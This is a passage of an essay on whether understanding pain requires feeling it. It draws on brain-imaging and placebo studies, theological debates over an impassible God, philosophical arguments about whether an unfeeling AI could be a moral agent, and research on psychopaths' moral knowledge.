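According to a popular theory, people understand each other's pain through resonance. When one person sees another hit her thumb with a hammer, his brain partly repeats what it would do if he had hit his own. Brain scans seem to support this. Two areas, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, become active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. If this activity replays the observer's own pain, people who have never felt pain should show little of this activity when they see someone else hurt.

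Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this prediction in *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009). They scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people as they looked at injuries to body parts and at faces in pain. Participants had to imagine what the person they saw was feeling, according to Medical Xpress' *I feel your pain* (2009). Jarrett's *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (2009) reports that both areas became active in both groups. Cognition and Culture's *Is resonance the cement of society?* treats this as a challenge to the idea that human sympathy and morality rest on resonance.

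This challenges one version of the idea, but it doesn't show that the patients shared the pain. *The Anatomy of Suffering* (Zaki, Wager and colleagues, 2016) points out that the same areas respond to arousal and attention, so their activity alone can't show what a person is feeling. This is also true of people who feel pain. Danziger's team suggested that the areas register how upsetting a sight is. Grief and social exclusion activate them too, and Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on their own sorrows. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds that a brain that grows up without pain may develop differently.

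The scans also showed differences between the groups. In the comparison group, people with more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex were more physically aroused, but this wasn't true of the patients. The patients' visual areas responded less, which the researchers took as a sign that the images stirred them less. Among the patients alone, those who scored higher on the empathy questionnaire had more activity in regions along the midline of the brain, which people use to work out what others are feeling. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, lists the ventromedial prefrontal cortex among these regions.

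The researchers concluded that the patients made up for missing resonance by perspective-taking, or imagining a situation from the other person's point of view. This fits the 2006 results, where empathy also predicted the patients' judgments but not other people's. But the two studies aren't independent, because the same lead researcher ran both and the condition is so rare that some patients may have taken part in both. Inferring perspective-taking from activity in the midline regions is also risky, for the reason Zaki and colleagues give about the insula.

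People born without a limb are a similar case. *Pain suffering and the self* describes how their anterior insula responds when they see another person's injury to the limb they lack. The paper attributes their distress, like that of people who feel no pain, to thinking about what the other person is going through, without a bodily sensation of their own to draw on.

Researchers have used these patients to support opposite conclusions. Cognition and Culture cites their normal brain responses as evidence against resonance, while Zaki and colleagues cite their blunted responses to other people's pain as a sign that one's own pain and other people's are connected. Both descriptions are accurate, since the patients' insula responded normally but their ratings of silent accidents were low.

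### Painkillers and other people's pain

Another way to study the connection is to dull the pain of people who normally feel it. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers a dummy pill and told them it was a strong painkiller. The Conversation's *Why it hurts to see others suffer* describes how the volunteers then received short, painful electric shocks to the hand, or saw a picture of someone they had just met receiving them. Those who believed in the pill felt less pain themselves, thought the shocks hurt the other person less, and found them less unpleasant to watch.

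In a second experiment, 50 people took the dummy painkiller and then another tablet, which the researchers told them would strengthen it. Half of them actually got naltrexone, which blocks the receptors that opioids and the body's own painkillers act on. Naltrexone largely undid the dummy pill's effect on both the volunteers' own pain and their response to the other person's. Karolinska Institutet (2015), where one of the researchers worked, said this strongly suggested that the opioid system is involved in empathy.

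Later experiments by members of the same Vienna laboratory have supported this only in part. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, 45 people had a dummy painkilling gel on the right hand only. It dulled pain in that hand, but they felt as much empathy for injured right hands in pictures as for injured left ones. In *Another's pain in my brain*, Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues likewise found no evidence that a placebo changes the part of empathy concerned with bodily sensation. If dulling pain does reduce empathy, it probably does so by making other people's pain less upsetting in general, rather than by numbing an imagined injury in the matching part of the body.

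Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, used the dummy pill again and also measured helping. Each of 90 students believed that a stranger was about to receive six painful shocks. The student could spare the stranger one to five of them by squeezing a handle hard enough. (The stranger worked for the experimenters and received none.) The 45 students who had taken the pill felt less pain themselves, but their responses to the stranger's pain hardly differed from those of the other 45. The effect sizes were 0.04 to 0.15, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 in an earlier experiment with a very similar design.

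The students on the pill helped less often than the others when squeezing would spare the stranger only one shock, but just as often when it would spare more.

Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove the influence of belief, since a person who thinks he has taken a painkiller may expect everything to seem less painful. They gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a dummy pill on another, and told them that both were meant to improve the brain scan. They predicted that naltrexone would make the shocks hurt more, but it made them hurt less and made another person's shocks less unpleasant to watch.

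| What the participants received | Own pain | Estimate of the other person's pain | Unpleasantness of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy pill (2015) | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Dummy gel on one hand (45 people) | Lower in that hand | No effect | No effect |
| Dummy pill (2022, 90 people) | Lower | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Naltrexone (2026, 35 people) | Lower for shocks, unchanged for cold water | No clear effect | Lower |

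Braunstein and colleagues say that the placebo findings all come from their own laboratory and still need independent replication. Studies using other methods give the findings some support. In research they cite, paracetamol reduced people's empathy for pain, and the hypnosis study found that people whose own pain was dulled by hypnosis had weaker brain responses to other people's pain.

The naltrexone study is too small to establish that a person's own pain affects how upset he is by someone else's but not how bad he thinks it is, though its results point that way. The effect sizes were 0.36 for unpleasantness and 0.21 for the estimate of the other person's pain, which is not much of a difference among 35 people. Studies of alcohol, MDMA and psilocybin show the same pattern.

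The helping experiment also gives weak evidence that being upset by someone's pain does more to prompt help than estimating that pain accurately. Students who found the stranger's shocks more unpleasant to watch helped somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.22), while their estimates of how painful the shocks were had almost no relation to how often they helped (0.01). These analyses were exploratory, and 0.22 is a weak correlation. If these results hold up, a person could learn from others exactly how much something hurts and still be slower to act.

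All of this evidence comes from people who have felt pain all their lives, so it can't show that feeling pain is necessary for empathy. A volunteer whose pain is dulled for an hour is like a sighted person in a blindfold, who hasn't had the years that someone born blind has had to learn other ways of crossing a room. At most, the placebo studies suggest that people who can feel pain use it when they respond to others. The patients show how people can respond when they have never felt pain.

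### A headache after a bereavement

People born unable to feel pain can still suffer from fear, loneliness and loss, and some have also felt physical pain. *Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a pain-insensitive patient whose only experience of pain was a headache after a bereavement. The report suggests that grief can cause physical pain even in someone who has never felt it before. Some other people with the condition have pain from damaged nerves.

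In Cath's terms, their understanding of pain is therefore probably more than bronze. Much of what is bad about pain is wanting it to stop, and anyone who has grieved knows what it is like to want a feeling to stop. It is harder to know whether a being with even less experience to draw on could extrapolate in this way, and no experiment on human beings can settle that.

The results count against the idea that exposure to harm is enough for understanding it. People who feel no pain are injured more than others, yet they rated silent injuries lower. A defender of the vulnerability-based account can answer that it always required a being to register harm as well as be exposed to it, and a boy who doesn't notice a nail in his foot isn't registering much harm even to himself. This is a good answer, but it makes feeling the more important condition, since exposure then matters mainly because it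 usually gives people something to feel.

The experiments also don't test most of what a good nurse does. The patients could recognise pain in a face and gauge it from a description, but they were worse at gauging it from an accident shown without sound. Their weaker emotional reaction to the accidents suggests that they might also be slower to act, but neither of Danziger's studies gave them anyone to help. Nor did anyone test whether they could fit their help to a particular person, which depends more on what they do after a fall than on how painful they rate it. A mother who has never felt pain can't tell from her own childhood how much her son's grazed knee hurts, but she can look at his face and ask him.

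## A God who knows suffering but cannot suffer

The God of classical theology cannot suffer in any way, unlike people born unable to feel pain, who still know fear, loneliness and grief. Theologians call this impassibility. Shields (1992), in *Hartshorne and Creel on Impassibility*, gives an early Christian version from Origen, who held that God feels only bliss and that nothing can alter it. Such a God is sentient, because bliss is a feeling, but nothing can harm him. The same tradition holds that he knows everything and is merciful. People have long disputed whether these claims are consistent. Their dispute matters here whether or not God exists, because it is about what someone who cannot be harmed could understand.

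### Why kings feel no pity

Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, defines pity as pain at the sight of an undeserved evil that we might expect to befall ourselves or a friend soon. He infers that people who think themselves immensely fortunate don't feel it. Neither do people who are completely ruined, because they suppose that the worst has already happened to them. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that suffering teaches compassion, since the ruined know more about misfortune than their neighbours do but feel no pity because they have nothing left to fear.

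Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a similar claim in *Emile* (1762), his book on education. In a passage that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum quotes in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), he says that kings have no pity for their subjects because they "count on never being human beings". He wants a tutor to show his pupil that the pupil could suffer the misfortunes of the poor at any moment.

But kings are human beings, and the French beheaded their king thirty-one years after Rousseau published this. The callous people in both books are wrong to believe they are safe. A king who thinks he has nothing in common with a peasant will probably misjudge the peasant's life too, so his callousness may come from that mistake. An impassible God who believes himself safe is right, so the example of kings doesn't show what he would feel.

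Nussbaum thinks that a sense of shared vulnerability helps people feel compassion but is not strictly necessary. She says compassion consists of three judgments: that someone's suffering is serious, that they didn't deserve it (or deserved less of it), and that their good is among one's own goals. The thought "this could happen to me" helps people make the third judgment, especially about strangers. A God who already loved everyone wouldn't need that help. If he also knew everything, Nussbaum says, he ought to know how much human suffering matters without considering any risk to himself.

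Nussbaum has trouble finding an example of compassion without shared risk. Zeus weeps for Sarpedon, but Sarpedon is his son. The Christian God suffers and dies as Jesus. A Buddhist who has escaped from suffering has at least been through it. Nussbaum admits that such cases usually meet Aristotle's condition. That leaves the imagined God, whom she has defined as all-knowing and loving. This example shows that such compassion is conceivable, but it gives no reason to expect that a being beyond harm would care about anyone.

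Her God may not be beyond harm either. If a person's good is among God's own goals, that person's ruin is a setback for God. Nussbaum accepts this, and says that anyone who feels compassion must make herself "vulnerable in the person of another". So on her view an onlooker can start out invulnerable but becomes vulnerable by feeling compassion, which partly supports the vulnerability-based account. Ancient philosophers who insisted that the gods are self-sufficient also denied that they feel compassion. Nussbaum traces this line of thought to Socrates, who held that a good person cannot be harmed. The Stoics who followed him thought compassion rested on a mistake about how much things like health and money matter. A Stoic sage can know all about a famine and feel no compassion for the hungry, because he doesn't think hunger matters much.

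### Mercy without the feeling

Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk and later archbishop, wanted God to be both impassible and merciful. In the *Proslogion*, he puts the difficulty to God. To be compassionate is to have a heart made wretched by the wretchedness of others, and an impassible God has no such heart. Anselm asks where the wretched then get their comfort, and answers that "we experience the effect of compassion, but thou dost not experience the feeling." God is compassionate only in the sense that he saves the wretched and spares sinners.

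*Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues* divides compassion into appreciating that someone is suffering, being distressed by it, and being moved to help. Anselm gives up the distress, but his God still sees people in their misery and rescues them, which is what someone trapped in a burning house would accept from a firefighter.

The effect alone can't be enough, though. Rain that ends a drought has the effect of mercy on a farmer, but rain isn't merciful. To be merciful, God must know about the farmer and send the rain for his sake. Anselm's answer therefore requires God to have a motive other than distress and to know what the farmer is going through, and Anselm takes both for granted in the chapter.

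Richard Creel tried to supply the motive in *Divine Impassibility* (1986). As Shields explains, Creel considers separately whether God's nature, will, knowledge and feelings are open to outside influence. In Creel's view, only God's knowledge is, because God learns what free people do as they do it. His bliss never varies, and he made all his decisions in eternity, when he chose a loving response to every possible situation. Feenstra (1988), in a review of *Divine Impassibility*, quotes Creel's example of a sinner who repents. God has always willed that she would meet his wrath if she did one thing and his forgiveness if she did another, so her repentance changes which of these she meets without changing his will.

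Feenstra objects that if wrath and forgiveness are no different in God, the words have lost their ordinary meaning. Shields doubts that God could choose all the responses in advance. Creel compares God's knowledge of possibilities to a pair of hinged sticks with an elastic band across the open ends. Anyone who opens them from shut to flat runs through the angles of every possible isosceles triangle, and can understand them all without examining each one. But God has to respond to each situation as well as understand the range. Shields argues that this would take either a formula or a separate decision for every case. He thinks no formula could capture how experiences feel, and Creel agrees that not even God can go through a continuum point by point.

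This matters most when help has to fit a particular person. "Comfort the frightened" covers infinitely many cases, but no one could infer from it that the man on the surgical ward wants to hear who will be watching his breathing. Creel's God could work that out at the time, since he knows events as they happen. But then the man would have influenced God's decision, so God's will would not be impassible.

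### Whether God can know what fear is

The philosopher David Blumenfeld argued in 1978 that an all-powerful God would be missing some knowledge. Yujin Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An all-knowing being fully understands every concept, including fear, frustration and despair.
2. Nobody can fully understand these concepts without having felt fear, frustration and despair.
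3. An all-powerful being can't feel them, because they involve a weakness that it doesn't have.
4. Therefore no being is both all-powerful and all-knowing.

The claim about weakness is plausible. Frustration requires wanting something one can't get. Fear requires believing that something could go badly for oneself, and an all-knowing being can't believe this by mistake, as a person can.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Nagasawa points out that this premise has to be a necessary truth, because if it merely happened to be true, an all-powerful God could make it false. Mary's room doesn't show that the premise is necessary, since David Lewis allowed that magic or neuroscience might give Mary the knowledge she would get from seeing a tomato. According to Nagasawa, Frank Jackson, who invented Mary, also thought that someone with the right false memories could understand an experience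 they had never had. A defender of Blumenfeld might claim only that God must at some time have been in a state that *feels* like fear, whatever caused it. That claim is harder to refute, and it is still a problem for a God who feels only bliss.

The philosopher Torin Alter has proposed three ways in which God could understand fear without having been afraid. God could look directly into the mind of a frightened person. He could be acquainted with the components of fear and work out what they would be like together. Or he could give himself a memory of a fear he never felt. Nagasawa's paper is mainly an attack on these proposals, which he thinks traditional believers can't accept:

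- If God learns about fear by looking into human minds, what he knows depends on creatures who might never have existed, yet God is supposed to depend on nothing outside himself.
- Working out what fear is like takes reasoning, whereas Thomas Aquinas taught that God sees all things at once.
- A false memory seems to require a brain, which God lacks, and a false belief about the past. Alter replies that God would know the memory was false. Nagasawa answers that one can believe something while knowing it to be false, which is a strange thing to say about anyone.

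These are objections to a particular picture of God. They don't show that Alter's methods would fail for a knower who depends on others and reasons step by step, as every human does. Working out what fear is like from its components is close to Cath's silver-standard knowledge.

In *Omniscience and experience*, Marcel Sarot (1991) takes a middle position. He thinks God doesn't have to share every feeling of his creatures, but must have had *some* experiences to know how experiences feel. Without any, God could still know a vast number of truths about experiences, but he would depend on his creatures to describe theirs and to tell him whether the descriptions were good. Many Christians would say that God learned what suffering is like by becoming human. Sarot objects that if God could learn this only by becoming human, human nature would be more perfect than God's in one respect, since it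 could know things that God's own nature could not.

### Grief from the inside

In *Omnisubjectivity*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that God grasps every conscious state of every creature from that creature's point of view. She models this on human empathy, using an example from Julinna Oxley. A woman who gets on well with her own mother wants to understand a friend whose mother has just died after the two had quarrelled for years. Imagining her own mother's death would mislead her, so she has to imagine her friend's grief, which may be mixed with anger and guilt, while remaining aware that she is not her friend. On Zagzebski's account, God does this perfectly for every conscious creature, including bats and fish. He has an exact copy of each state, as strong as the original, and knows that it is a copy.

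If this is possible, God's knowledge of suffering is complete, but it is hard to see how he could have that knowledge and remain impassible. In the same paper, Zagzebski says that one can copy a friend's judgment without sharing it, by following the reasoning without agreeing, but that "a copy of an emotion is an emotion." By that standard, God feels every creature's terror. Zagzebski leaves open whether this is compatible with God's other traditional attributes.

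Her later work takes a different view. In her 2023 book, also called *Omnisubjectivity*, God is present in a person's pain and grasps it as that person does. But William Hasker (2025), in an article on the book, quotes her as saying that God empathises with grief without grieving. Zagzebski (2025), in *Replies to Comments on Omnisubjectivity*, also insists that knowing what hate is like is not the same as hating. She takes up an example from the philosopher T. J. Mawson, who notes that remembering yesterday's headache doesn't delay recovery from it.

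The headache example is weaker than it seems, because the person recalling the headache has had one. Zagzebski also remarks that good experiences are better than an imaginative grasp of them and that, if so, bad experiences are worse. A critic can then ask whether God's grasp of a headache leaves out what makes it bad. Zagzebski could reply that God knows exactly how much it hurts without being hurt. That may be true, but Blumenfeld denies it in his second premise, so she needs another argument for it.

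Creel faces the same difficulty. He concedes that to know a feeling is to have it in some sense, but thinks God has it at a distance, as something derived from someone else. Otherwise God would be drunk whenever anyone was. Shields accepts the distance but denies that it leaves God unaffected. He says that while he was writing his article, his skin itched less and his muscles grew stiffer, but he remained absorbed in thought. God might likewise be steadily happy overall and still be affected by particular griefs. This view is attractive, but it gives up strict impassibility.

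Waiting raises a further problem, because many theologians hold that God is outside time. A patient who waits four days for a biopsy result suffers partly from how slowly the days pass. Zagzebski answers that a reader can grasp a character's long wait in a few seconds. Hasker replies that God's contact with the patient's mind is supposed to be direct, and that watching a dive directly takes as long as the dive. He concludes that a God who grasps every experience must exist in time. Zagzebski thinks direct contact needn't be simultaneous.

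More recently, Zagzebski has concluded that God is a co-subject of every conscious state she has. If the same holds for everyone, God is one of the subjects of every toothache, and it is hard to say that he cannot suffer.

### How much mercy needs to know

If Blumenfeld's argument about complete knowledge succeeds, there is something about fear that God doesn't know. He may still know enough to be merciful to a frightened person, because mercy may not require complete knowledge. Anselm and Creel need God to know only enough for mercy, while Zagzebski is trying to show that his knowledge is complete.

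Knowing exactly how a person feels can even be misleading about how badly off they are. Nussbaum cites Adam Smith's example of a man who has lost his reason and who laughs and sings, unaware of his condition. Anyone humane pities him, but someone who shared his state of mind exactly would be cheerful. To see that something terrible has happened to him, God has to know what he has lost. (Outsiders can misjudge how badly off someone is, as many doctors seem to do with disabled people.) Hasker adds that God shouldn't share every feeling he understands. If a man is pleased to have got away with something wicked, a good God will fully understand the man's pleasure without sharing it.

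A toothache is different, since most of what is bad about it is how it feels. Suppose God knows only what the philosopher Anthony Kenny calls the "information content" of experience (quoted in Shields), without the pleasure or pain. He still knows that one toothache is worse than another, what the sufferer would give to be rid of it, and which treatment would work. He could decide whom to help first and how. If he also loves the sufferer, he has a reason to help. That seems enough for mercy, even if he doesn't know what a toothache feels like.

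It is enough only because theologians also credit God with a loving nature and knowledge of every fact about the tooth and its owner. A person who had never felt pain would have to learn those facts, and would get some of them wrong.

John Keller, in *On Omnisubjectivity* (2025), doubts that anyone, even God, could have a perfect first-person grasp of all other minds, and he doesn't think it would add much. As Zagzebski describes his view, if God knew perfectly what it is like to be Keller's wife, but only as one person knows another, that knowledge would already be unlimited understanding and a source of unlimited comfort to her. Zagzebski replies that a first-person grasp would let God love her more perfectly, judge her more justly and care for her more completely.

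She may be right that it would make God's love more perfect, but what it would change for Keller's wife is less clear. A God with perfect knowledge of her from outside already knows what would console her, even if she can't put it into words. She might still find it easier to pray to a God who has been afraid, just as some patients in drug treatment would rather talk to a counsellor who has been addicted. That is a good reason for a Christian to tell her about Jesus, but the reason is about whom she can trust, and a God who had never been afraid could also know whom she can trust.

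## The moral zombie, an agent that feels nothing

The God of classical theology can't suffer, but he feels bliss, knows everything and loves his creatures. An agent could instead have no feelings at all, good or bad, and have to learn about harm from others. Philosophers of mind already discuss a similar case, the zombie. This is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule, and so behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. It yells when it burns its hand but feels no pain. Philosophers usually bring up zombies to argue that consciousness is more than the physical body. Carissa Véliz, in *Moral zombies* (2021), uses them to ask whether an agent without feelings could be moral. We can't answer that question by studying real physicians and judges, because all of them have felt something.

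### Stepping off a foot

Véliz's moral zombie gives to charity, defends people against injustice and occasionally betrays a friend. It doesn't rejoice when it saves a life or feel guilty when it takes one. She accepts that people can imagine such a creature and that it would do a lot of good and harm. But hurricanes do harm too, and nobody thinks they are moral agents. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and can answer for what it does, and she denies that a zombie could be one. Her argument is roughly this:

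1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons. It isn't enough for its behaviour to match what morality requires.
2. A fact is a reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it because it understands why it matters morally.
3. To understand why it matters that an act hurts someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is.
4. An agent that feels nothing has no such experience and can't care about anything.
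5. So it isn't a moral agent, however well it behaves.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz thinks it is unclear whether the zombie has responded to the reason the woman gave. Likewise, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping without knowing how aching arms feel. In Véliz's view, the person's struggle is not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction.

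She also explains that when people think about doing something, they imagine the consequences and their bodies react. Someone who pictures slamming a car door on a child's fingers will probably flinch. Véliz calls this an "internal moral lab". The flinch gives people some idea of how bad the act would be and puts them off doing it. For an AI that feels nothing, she says, values would at most be "items on a list", perhaps each with a number for its weight. Such a list could rank cruelty as worse than rudeness, but the AI wouldn't mind either. Here she follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

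According to Véliz, a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but needn't have had every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain, though having had a similar experience helps. A physician who has never had cancer is therefore not a counterexample to her view, because that physician has felt other pain, such as toothache.

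Taken literally, even this modest requirement would exclude people born unable to feel pain, who judged pain from faces and written descriptions about as well as anyone else. Véliz would presumably accept their grief and loneliness as meeting the requirement, because she includes the unpleasantness of enmity among the feelings an AI lacks. But if any bad feeling is enough, people must be able to draw on grief to get some idea of how a burn feels, and she doesn't explain how.

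Véliz doubts that rules could replace feeling. A programmer who wanted a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add exceptions for vaccines and other cases, but the machine would still go wrong in the first situation nobody had foreseen. This is a problem for any agent that runs on a list of rules, but it doesn't show that feeling is the only alternative.

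She also worries that if people start blaming algorithms, the companies that make and use them will escape responsibility. That would be a reason not to *treat* machines as moral agents, even if some of them were.

### A robot that wants people to be well

Jen Semler, whose doctoral thesis at Oxford Véliz supervised, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines computer scientists asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that the robot would need to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and that it could do all of this without feeling anything.

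To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs and desires, and these often don't feel like anything even in people. A woman takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief comes with no sensation. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without craving it. Semler prefers to define a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. Philosophers also call this view Humean, so both sides can claim Hume. He wrote that some calm passions are known more by their effects than by how they feel, which fits Semler's definition.

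Hurting someone is wrong partly because of how pain feels, so the concept of pain looks like a harder case. Semler replies that people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when somebody else is in pain. An agent with this concept knows that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It lacks only the knowledge of how pain feels. She thinks the rest is enough for the agent to know what its obligations are and how to fulfil them. She adds that nobody fully grasps any concept, so the agent needn't fully grasp this one.

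The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that moral concepts are like colour concepts. A blind person with a device that measured light could reason about colours in most of the ways sighted people do, but would miss the connections between colours and moods. Semler answers that a blind person can learn that blue makes people calm, and might work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. The experiments on people born blind support her, since the participants reasoned sensibly about the colours of objects they had never heard of. But the participants had a lifetime of other experiences to help them, including calm and anger.

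Semler breaks responding to moral reasons into parts. Suppose a man can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that wouldn't injure anyone. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short way, and be ready to change his mind if the bystander leaves. He could learn about the bystander by looking or from a phone call, and he doesn't need to feel a pang. Most people would feel one, but Semler thinks it is a mistake to assume that the usual way of doing something is the only way. Feelings also mislead people. She cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

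Semler's account gives a plausible answer to the example of the foot. A machine that only followed an instruction to get off people's feet would do so even if its weight was stopping a wound from bleeding, while a machine that responded to reasons would stay where it was and explain why. This difference is real, and it doesn't seem to depend on feeling.

Véliz could reply that the second machine still doesn't care about the woman. The disagreement is then about whether an agent that feels nothing can care about someone by wanting her to be well. Semler thinks such an agent can want this, and might even have more desires for others than for itself, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying its own. She says little about where such desires would come from. Researchers have begun to use simulated agents to study what makes one agent help another.

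Alison Hills lists six abilities involved in moral understanding without mentioning feeling in any of them. Paulina Sliwa gives feelings a larger role, but Semler points out that even on Sliwa's account they are only one of several ways to find out that an act is wrong.

### From sadness to depression

If a little experience of pain is enough, as Véliz says, people must somehow extrapolate from it to harms they have never suffered. Semler argues that people understand those harms through what they know about others, rather than by extrapolation, and that an agent without feelings could know the same things. She describes a woman called Mel, who has often been sad but never depressed. If Mel tells a depressed friend that she understands because she has been sad too, the friend can reasonably object. Someone who has never been a refugee can still see that being one matters morally. Nobody can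 imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand that it is wrong to make one suffer, and why.

The example of Mel shows that ordinary sadness isn't sufficient for understanding depression, but Véliz's argument only requires it to be necessary. If Mel reads a memoir of depression, words like "empty" and "dread" will mean something to her partly because she has felt milder versions of both. The example doesn't show how much of the memoir she would understand if she had never felt anything.

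The case of Robert Klitzman, the psychiatrist who became depressed, is a problem for both Véliz and Semler. He had presumably been sad before, and he had a professional's third-person knowledge of depression, but by his own account he still hadn't appreciated what his patients went through. So a little experience may not give people as much understanding as Véliz needs it to, and the third-person concept may leave out something a psychiatrist would want to know. Semler can reply that Klitzman was obviously a moral agent before his illness. He was, but so is nearly every adult, including many who respond badly to other people's suffering. Even if she is right that an unfeeling agent could be a moral agent, it might still misjudge how bad depression is.

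The refugee is a better example for Semler. Much of what is bad about being a refugee can be stated as plain facts: a man can't go home, can't legally work and doesn't know where his brother is. An agent without feelings could learn these facts and see how they wreck his plans. She cites Lidal Dror's similar argument about oppression. An unfeeling agent should find it easiest to understand harms that consist mainly of lost options, and hardest to understand harms like toothache, which are bad mainly because of how they feel.

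People don't know what an octopus's suffering is like, but they assume it is unpleasant, and they know from their own lives what unpleasantness is. The octopus example therefore doesn't show that this knowledge is unnecessary. To show that, Semler would have to find someone who had never felt anything unpleasant and still understood why the octopus matters.

Semler admits that her view is partly speculative, because the people in her examples are all conscious and no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think that feeling is necessary. In her view, they should explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and why having felt some pain would help an agent understand morality more broadly.

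Even a stubbed toe might teach someone the basic fact that a person can want a state to end simply because of how it feels. It gives almost no idea of how much worse torture or the death of a child is, but other people can then explain that a harm is far worse, lasts for years, or has no end in sight. Similarly, someone who has tasted one slightly sweet thing can make some sense of "much sweeter", while someone who has never tasted anything may not.

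This is probably Véliz's best defence, but it makes her inner lab less useful than she suggests. People flinch when they see someone trap a finger because they remember something like it. Most people have no such memories of torture, so they have to rely on what others tell them, as an unfeeling agent would.

### How an unfeeling agent could know that pain is bad

An agent that feels nothing could see people pull their hands away from stoves, groan and pay for anaesthetics, and infer that they are trying to avoid something. But the agent would avoid things too, just as a robot steers away from the top of a staircase, presumably without feeling anything unpleasant. If it judged people by its own case, it would conclude that they avoid stoves without feeling anything either. To learn that stoves *hurt*, and that pain is bad, it would have to rely on what people who feel pain say about it.

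Knowledge learned from others is still knowledge, and most people who know that the sun is hot inside learned it that way. But somebody had to find out that pain is bad by feeling it. Véliz may therefore be right that a community can't know what is bad about pain unless someone has felt it, but wrong that every individual who knows this must have felt pain.

Semler's example makes it easy to miss that a zombie's fluency can't show how an agent without feelings could learn about pain. She imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She asks why its lack of feeling should stop people from holding it responsible. But philosophers define zombies as talking exactly like people, so it would say the same things even in a world where everyone was a zombie and nobody had ever been in pain. Engineers who wanted to build an agent without feelings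 couldn't give it the right words just by defining it that way.

An agent that relies on other people's knowledge of harm is in trouble when they lack that knowledge too. Before Carmita Wood and other women settled on the term "sexual harassment", the agent might have found no general description of the harm to learn from. But people who feel pain also rely on what others tell them, and sometimes they pick up mistakes. The doctors who thought that patients with spinal cord injuries couldn't feel a biopsy needle in the leg presumably knew how needles feel. An agent that had never felt one would have done better than these doctors by believing the patients.

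### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopaths are callous and manipulative and feel little remorse, but many can say which acts are wrong and why. This makes them the nearest human example of an agent that knows about wrongs only from others. Véliz thinks they show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, because they can report what other people believe about right and wrong but have no convictions of their own. Since psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, she concludes that sentience, though necessary for moral agency, isn't sufficient either. Semler replies that psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand morality and ignore it. If they aren't moral agents, the reason might be their poor self-control rather than their lack of empathy.

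Psychologists have tested psychopaths' moral knowledge with a distinction that children grasp from about the age of three. Children say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 James Blair asked a small group of imprisoned psychopaths to make similar judgments, and they tended to say that every transgression was wrong no matter who allowed it. He suspected they were trying to seem reformed to get out sooner. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later removed this temptation by telling prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopaths then sorted the acts about as well as anyone else.

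Neil Levy, in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013), objects that this changed the question. Blair had asked the prisoners what they themselves thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni's team asked what most people would think. An anthropologist can answer the second kind of question about a village whose taboos she doesn't share. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, which makes sense if they were working out how other people use moral words. Prisoners with more severe emotional symptoms also did somewhat worse. Levy concludes that psychopaths can learn the rules without believing them.

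Other research fits the idea that people can know the rules and not be moved by them, though it also suggests that psychopaths' knowledge has gaps. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) report that these traits changed what people chose but not what they judged to be right. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles and don't isolate judgments about causing distress. That study asked about distress and physical harm separately, and found that psychopathy did affect people's judgments. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an American study in which people high in psychopathy seemed to differ from others both in what they thought society would accept and in what they accepted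 themselves.

Levy also quotes a rapist who knew that his victims were frightened but said he didn't understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." His own experience of fear misled him. Véliz could say that he lacked the relevant experience, since his fear didn't feel bad. But he could also have believed his victims. An agent that had never been afraid would have had no experience of its own that seemed to contradict them.

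Véliz suggests that psychopaths may be callous because they feel less pain than other people. If so, sympathy might require a minimum sensitivity to pain. In *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy* (2024), Alshukri, Lyons and colleagues tested 49 adults who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. A machine pressed on one of their fingernails, sometimes lightly and sometimes painfully, and they rated each press from 0 to 100. They also rated pictures of painful accidents, such as a hand trapped in a car door.

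| | High psychopathy | Low psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Own pain, averaged over light and painful presses | 34.0 | 40.4 |
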